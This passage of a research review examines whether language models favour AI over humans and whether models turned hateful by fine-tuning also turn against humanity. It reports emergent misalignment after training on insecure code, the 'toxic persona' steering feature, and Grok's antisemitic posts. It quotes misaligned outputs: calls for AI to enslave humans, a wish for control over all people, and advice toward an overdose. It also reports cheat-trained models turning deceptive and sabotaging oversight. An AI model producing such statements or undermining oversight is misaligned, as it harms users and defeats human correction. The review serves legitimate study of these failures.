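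These results fit conformity better than attachment to one's own kind. Wang and colleagues treat the bias as an intrinsic tendency absorbed from human society, whereas in Chen's account an agent copies the conduct it observes and uses the label to decide whom to copy. If Chen's explanation also applies to how AI agents treat humans, an agent that sees other AI agents treat people well should do the same, but it should copy contempt just as readily. A good personal record may also protect an outsider. When a groupmate had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models favoured the outsider. Chen's societies had no human members, however, so applying any of this to humans is an extrapolation.

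### Preferring what models write

Outside the laboratory, there may be nobody to tell a model which group it is dealing with, but a text's style can reveal whether a person or a machine wrote it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models treat human and AI writing differently. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. Each model then saw a human description and an AI one, without being told who had written them, and recommended one of the two items. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever description came first.

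For comparison, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice for the texts written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of choices that favored the AI description.

| | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
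| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Part of the preference could be for better writing, since people also tended to choose GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only how much more often models chose the AI text than people did. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people notice everything that makes a description good, and only about six people judged each kind of item. Content could also matter, since the models wrote the film summaries from the title and year alone and may have mentioned different parts of the plot. Quality is a poor explanation for the product results, though, because people chose the AI text only about a third of the time and models chose it much more often.

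Style is a more likely cause, and it need not involve any idea of "us", just as a reader who grew up with crime novels may prefer them without feeling loyal to crime novelists. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether models particularly liked their own writing. They chose it only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's popularity and each judge's general liking for AI text (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to its business, but the calculation uses Laurito's public data.

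Żatuchin also describes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models judging text give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Models may therefore favor AI prose because it is easier for them to predict. Laurito and colleagues also suggest that models may react against signs of an author's class, race or nationality that AI prose lacks. If so, the apparent bias against humans would partly be the familiar bias against people of certain classes, races or nationalities.

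Some models may still favor their own work in particular. Żatuchin's review of later research cites studies that found such a preference, including *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025). The preference was strongest in a few leading models. Whatever the cause, a jobseeker who writes her own application could lose out to one who uses a chatbot, even if the model has no hostility toward humans.

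Researchers can test whether a model favors human authors, rather than just preferring their writing, by keeping a text the same and changing its stated author. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) paired 30 retellings of a short anecdote by the French writer Raymond Queneau, each in a different style, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Thirteen models chose which version better matched each style. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's text appeared to be human.

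The AI text's share was 34.3 percentage points higher under the false label than under the true one. Among 556 people, the difference was 13.7 points. The models were more biased against AI writing than people were, the opposite of what we would expect if they were loyal to AI. The bias remained when the label described the author as "an award-winning AI", and it extended to texts by 14 models. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned it from human culture, but they did not test this by varying the training data.

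Models respond quite differently to a label that says a text is their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that all ten models tested gave higher scores to text labelled as theirs than to text labelled as someone else's. Their preference for their own work largely disappeared when the researchers removed the labels and controlled for other influences. The tasks in these two studies differ, but together they suggest that a model can favour text labelled as its own and still disfavour text labelled "AI-generated", whereas a model that treated AI systems as its ingroup should favour both.

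### Whom a model means by "we"

A model can favour its own group only if it has some idea of which group it belongs to, and that idea changes with context. Assistants sometimes include themselves among humans. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI, checks for phrases such as "we humans", "our species" and "as people, we tend to", unless the user has asked the assistant to play a person. It does not count the "we" in "we can work on this together", which refers to the assistant and the user.

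A model can write as a human even when the prompt asks for an AI narrator. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes asking a model for a diary entry by a fictional AI. About half the entries described an AI's day, and the rest described a human's. When asked whether it was conscious, the model answered as an AI language model. The paper argues that "I" does not refer to the model in either case, because the model writes as whichever speaker the context makes likely. The same could be true of "we", in which case a model would have no permanent ingroup from which to exclude humans.

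There is some evidence, however, that a model favours whatever identity it has in a given context. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be. Its explanation is that they associate "me" with "good" before they have much idea of who "me" is. If models treat "us" in the same way, they could consistently favour their own group even as the context changes which group that is. A model that treated humans well when writing as a member of a family might then treat them differently when told it belonged to a team of AI agents, so developers would need to test it in both roles.

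Agents that work together for a long time may also develop a more settled meaning of "we". Soffer and colleagues mention a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents developed a shared identity, called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective", and strongly pressured each other to conform. A shared identity does not by itself imply hostility to outsiders, and on Chen's account, how the swarm's members treated people would matter most.

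Developers have good reason to train assistants not to say "we humans", because it is false when an assistant says it. But the phrase also groups the assistant with humans, so training it out might make the distinction between AI and humans more prominent to the assistant. Researchers could test this by repeating Soffer's experiment on the same model before and after such training.

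## Does a model that turns hateful toward groups also turn against humanity?

After researchers trained them to write bad computer code, some language models praised Nazis and also claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers hadn't trained them on hateful text, so both kinds of hostility were side effects. The two could therefore have a common cause inside a model, even if neither follows logically from the other.

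### What bad code did to a chatbot

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers first reported this in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

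To measure misalignment, researchers asked both the fine-tuned model and the original eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. The ordinary version of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

Fortune (2025) reported some of the researchers' examples, in which fine-tuned models called Hitler a "misunderstood genius", suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills, and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers described their model as "anti-human". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also lists "rampant sexism" among the behaviours.

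Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for reasons such as teaching. None of them became malicious in the same way, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. The researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. A programmer who slips flaws into someone's code without warning probably means harm, but probably doesn't if the user asked for them.

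The effect ranged from nearly absent in weaker models to about 50% of answers in GPT-4.1. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found it even in a model with half a billion parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which examined over a million answers, found it consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It also found that models learn the training task before they become misaligned, so a developer could avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubt that this simple remedy would work. But both studies found that larger or more capable models tend to be more susceptible, which is a reason to take the effect seriously in newer models.

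### A malicious character inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for an explanation. They first showed that training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on the code. Rewarding a reasoning model (one that writes out its thoughts before answering) for wrong answers also had this effect.

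They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features. It had 2.1 million features, only 64 of which could be active for each word or piece of a word. They compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 that had become more active. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and kept the ten with the greatest effect.

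The most influential feature, which OpenAI's researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) gives three examples: a German airman who laughs about firing on a crowd in a market square, a woman in a story who schemes to make a famous wizard marry her, and a man who boasts of a system for seducing any woman he meets. OpenAI labels them a Nazi war criminal, a fiction villain and a misogynist. All three have bad character, but they don't share a target, and the schemer doesn't seem to hate any group.

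To test whether this feature caused the misbehaviour, the researchers changed its strength directly. If **h** is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer, and **d** is the feature's direction, the altered activity is

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but had less effect on the one trained on bad legal information.

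The strengthened model's answers are the best evidence that hostility toward particular groups and hostility toward humanity share a cause. When a user asked which historical events it would change, it proposed enslaving and executing far more of North America's native people, and making a fortune from furs. When a user offered it one wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". A single feature could therefore produce both contempt for a particular group and a wish to dominate everyone. But the researchers published only a few such answers, and they describe the style as that of a comically evil character. Wanting power over all people is also different from hating them.

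A further test helps explain why training on wrong answers would bring out this character. When the researchers strengthened the feature in the original model, the model became better at predicting the bad advice and worse at predicting almost all of the good advice. So a model can improve at its training task by becoming more like someone who gives bad advice, and it picks up that person's other habits as well. One reasoning model, after being rewarded for insecure code, wrote that it should answer a question about men and women as a "bad boy persona", then told the user that men lead and women support.

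### Whether one character explains both hostilities

A model starts each conversation fresh, so it could praise Hitler as one character in one conversation and call for human slavery as a different character in another. Suppose it praises Nazis in 10% of its answers about history and calls for AI to enslave humans in 10% of its answers about the future. If the two are unrelated, about 1% of conversations that raise both subjects will contain both answers. If the same character always produces both, 10% will. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using only an overall rate of misaligned answers.

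OpenAI's scoring also combined the two kinds of hostility. Its grader counted racist statements, sexist statements and fantasies about "the destruction of humanity" as evil on the same five-point scale. Only three of its 44 main questions asked for opinions about humans, such as the worst things about them. The main score combined these with questions about health, money and many other topics. Separate results for those three questions would measure a model's stance toward humanity better than the total does.

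Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that different training led to different misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. Several of the ten influential features concerned sarcasm, and strengthening one of these did cause factual errors. If malice takes several forms, group hatred and hostility to humans might not always appear together.

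*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes a simpler explanation, in which fine-tuning undid much of the model's "superego". The model would then repeat things from its web training text that it had previously learned to hold back. If so, its racism and its fantasies of robot rule might have nothing in common except that both came from that text.

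Removing a filter doesn't seem to be enough to make a model broadly malicious. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while the models they trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious. OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse requests. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it became broadly malicious only after fine-tuning on wrong answers.

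The rival explanation may still be partly right. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became less active after training on bad advice, and found that some of them normally suppress misalignment. A model may turn malicious both because it loses its usual character and because it takes on a worse one.

### Which groups a malicious model attacked

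If a malicious model hated humans as such, it should be about as hostile to one group as to another. The most relevant figures come from AE Studio, a former technology consultancy that now researches AI alignment and sells alignment services. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article by the firm's research director and chief executive, describes how the firm fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The firm then asked the model more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it would prefer for various groups of people.

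Jews were the most frequent target of extreme hostility. The model produced attacks on them nearly five times as often as negative statements about black people. It gave hostile answers to 10% of questions about Arabs, 7% of those about Muslims, and fewer than 5% of those about Hispanics, black people, Buddhists or Christians.

Questions about white people produced the most worrying answers, but these contradicted each other. One answer expressed a wish for "the complete eradication of the White race", while another described an imagined world where "only White babies are born". A racist with consistent views would not want both, so the model seems to have written as different racists in different answers.

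An even hatred of humans would not predict these results, because Buddhists are just as human as Jews. To see how much room they leave for such a hatred, suppose that the share of hostile answers about a group *g* has two parts:

hostile share for *g* = *c* + *s*(*g*)

Here *c* is the hostility that the model would express toward any humans, and *s*(*g*) is the extra hostility toward group *g*. If neither part can be negative, *c* can't be larger than the lowest share for any group, which was under 5%. More than half of the 10% for Arabs, for instance, must then have been hostility specific to Arabs.

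This limit is only rough. Some safety training may have survived the fine-tuning and protected certain groups more than others, which would make *c* look too small. A malicious character might also want to harm everyone but express that through the most notorious kind of hatred, just as a vandal with a grudge against a whole town might paint a swastika on the town hall because he knows it will upset people.

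A model's training text may also make some groups easier to attack. The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* describes research in *American Psychologist* which found that a language model associated Jews with high competence and low warmth. The researchers linked this combination to envy and to stories about manipulation. A hostile character could easily use these associations, whoever else it disliked.

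AE Studio has a commercial interest in alarming results, and Berg and Rosenblatt don't explain how it decided which answers were hostile. They give no percentage for Jews, but nearly five times a share below 5% would be below 25%, so if the two figures are comparable, most answers about Jews were not extremely hostile. They also report no questions about humans in general, which would have been the most useful comparison.

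Some of the other answers they quote sound more like attempts to seize power than hatred of a group. In one, the model's stated aim was to turn members of Congress into "AI puppets under my control". In another, it expressed hope that industrial espionage would help China in its "rightful rise" as a global leader, which fits poorly with hostility toward all humans.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published a series of antisemitic posts. In one that PolitiFact quotes, Grok wrote that half-hearted responses fail and ended with "go big or go extinct". This seems to express a wish for some group to survive, so it sounds more like a nationalist's warning than a misanthrope's. Grok later called its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism.

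Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Tech Policy Press instead blamed Grok's instructions to "not shy away from making politically incorrect claims" and to assume that media sources were biased. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), the law professor Nate Persily raised both possibilities and thought the posts would be less interesting if users had tricked the chatbot into making them.

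Neither explanation requires Grok to have had a lasting hatred of anyone. If Musk is right, it wrote what its users wanted. If the instructions were to blame, they led it to write like an online provocateur, a familiar kind of human who usually has political friends as well as enemies. An instruction to be politically incorrect is unlikely to make a model write as a machine that despises mankind.

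Public discussion of Grok focused on its treatment of particular groups. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what the company did to prevent antisemitic conspiracy theories and tropes. Two months earlier, according to Tech Policy Press, Grok had claimed that South Africa was committing "white genocide", a story that presents one group as the victim of another.

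This is consistent with group hatred without misanthropy, but doesn't establish it. Journalists and politicians had good reason to quote the posts that threatened identifiable people, and might have ignored a gloomy remark about the human race. There is no evidence that Grok turned against humans in general, but nobody appears to have gone through its July 2025 posts to check.

### Training a model on group hatred itself

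AE Studio and the other researchers trained their models on bad code or bad advice, and Grok's developers changed its instructions. None of them made a model hateful by training it on more group hatred. A hidden security flaw can harm anyone who runs the code, whatever their religion or nationality, so emergent misalignment shows that training a model to harm people indiscriminately can also make it hateful toward particular groups. The argument from hateful text depends on the reverse effect, that training a model to hate particular groups makes it hostile to people in general.

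Like Marks and colleagues, OpenAI suggests predicting the effects of training by asking what sort of person would do well at it. Someone who secretly sabotages strangers' code is probably a danger to everybody, but someone who excels at abusing immigrants might be kind to his neighbours. This method therefore predicts different results from the two kinds of training, although a model might still learn the abusive manner better than the private kindness.

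No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on hateful text about groups and then asked it about humanity. Hu and colleagues' experiments with partisan tweets came closest. Their results were evidence against general malice, but the researchers did not ask the models about humans.

It is also unclear how much of the malicious character comes from stories about evil machines. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining text about AI, including one that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI. This text changed how the models behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Human villains may be enough to produce the character, and the three villains OpenAI lists as examples for the toxic persona feature are all human or come from stories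 about people.

A model that adopted a human villain's attitudes could still threaten humanity if it saw AI as its own group. A white supremacist thinks his own kind should rule and others should serve, and an AI with the same attitude might well say that AI should enslave humans. This explanation is speculative.

Researchers could test whether hateful training teaches a model general malice or teaches it to put its own kind first. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on attacks on immigrants and another on equally abusive text that singles out no group. They could then ask each copy AE Studio's questions, with "humans" added to the list, and have it answer both as an AI and as a human character. A model that had learned general malice should be hostile to people in either role. One that had learned to put its own kind first should want AI to rule only when writing as an AI.

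### What a model says and what it does

Most of this evidence consists of models' answers to questions, such as statements that AI should enslave humans, rather than harmful actions. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Their models usually still refused harmful requests, which shows that what a model says can differ greatly from what it does. Such a model might endorse tyranny, then politely refuse to help a user commit a crime.

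Some of the evidence goes beyond hateful remarks. The fine-tuned models violated ethical norms more often in a benchmark of social decisions and were more willing to deceive. They also kept writing insecure code, which could do damage if someone used it. But none of these tests required the models to choose between humanity and something else, or compared how they treated different human groups.

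A model's description of itself can reflect a real change in its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 first to become misaligned and then to recover. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original or recovered models did. These ratings don't specify whom the models would harm, but researchers could use the same method to ask about immigrants, Jews and humans separately.

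A model can also act harmfully without saying anything hateful, so judging it only by its opinions about people can miss the problem. OpenAI trained models to cheat on real programming problems, and the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. One of them still scored 0% on the main test for misaligned answers, even though its toxic persona feature had become more active.

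Recovery can be misleading for the same reason. When OpenAI retrained a model that had learned to write insecure code, 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to almost none. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving about 0.5% of answers misaligned. But in the model retrained on health advice, the toxic persona feature, which had helped produce the misaligned answers, remained more active than it had been before any fine-tuning.
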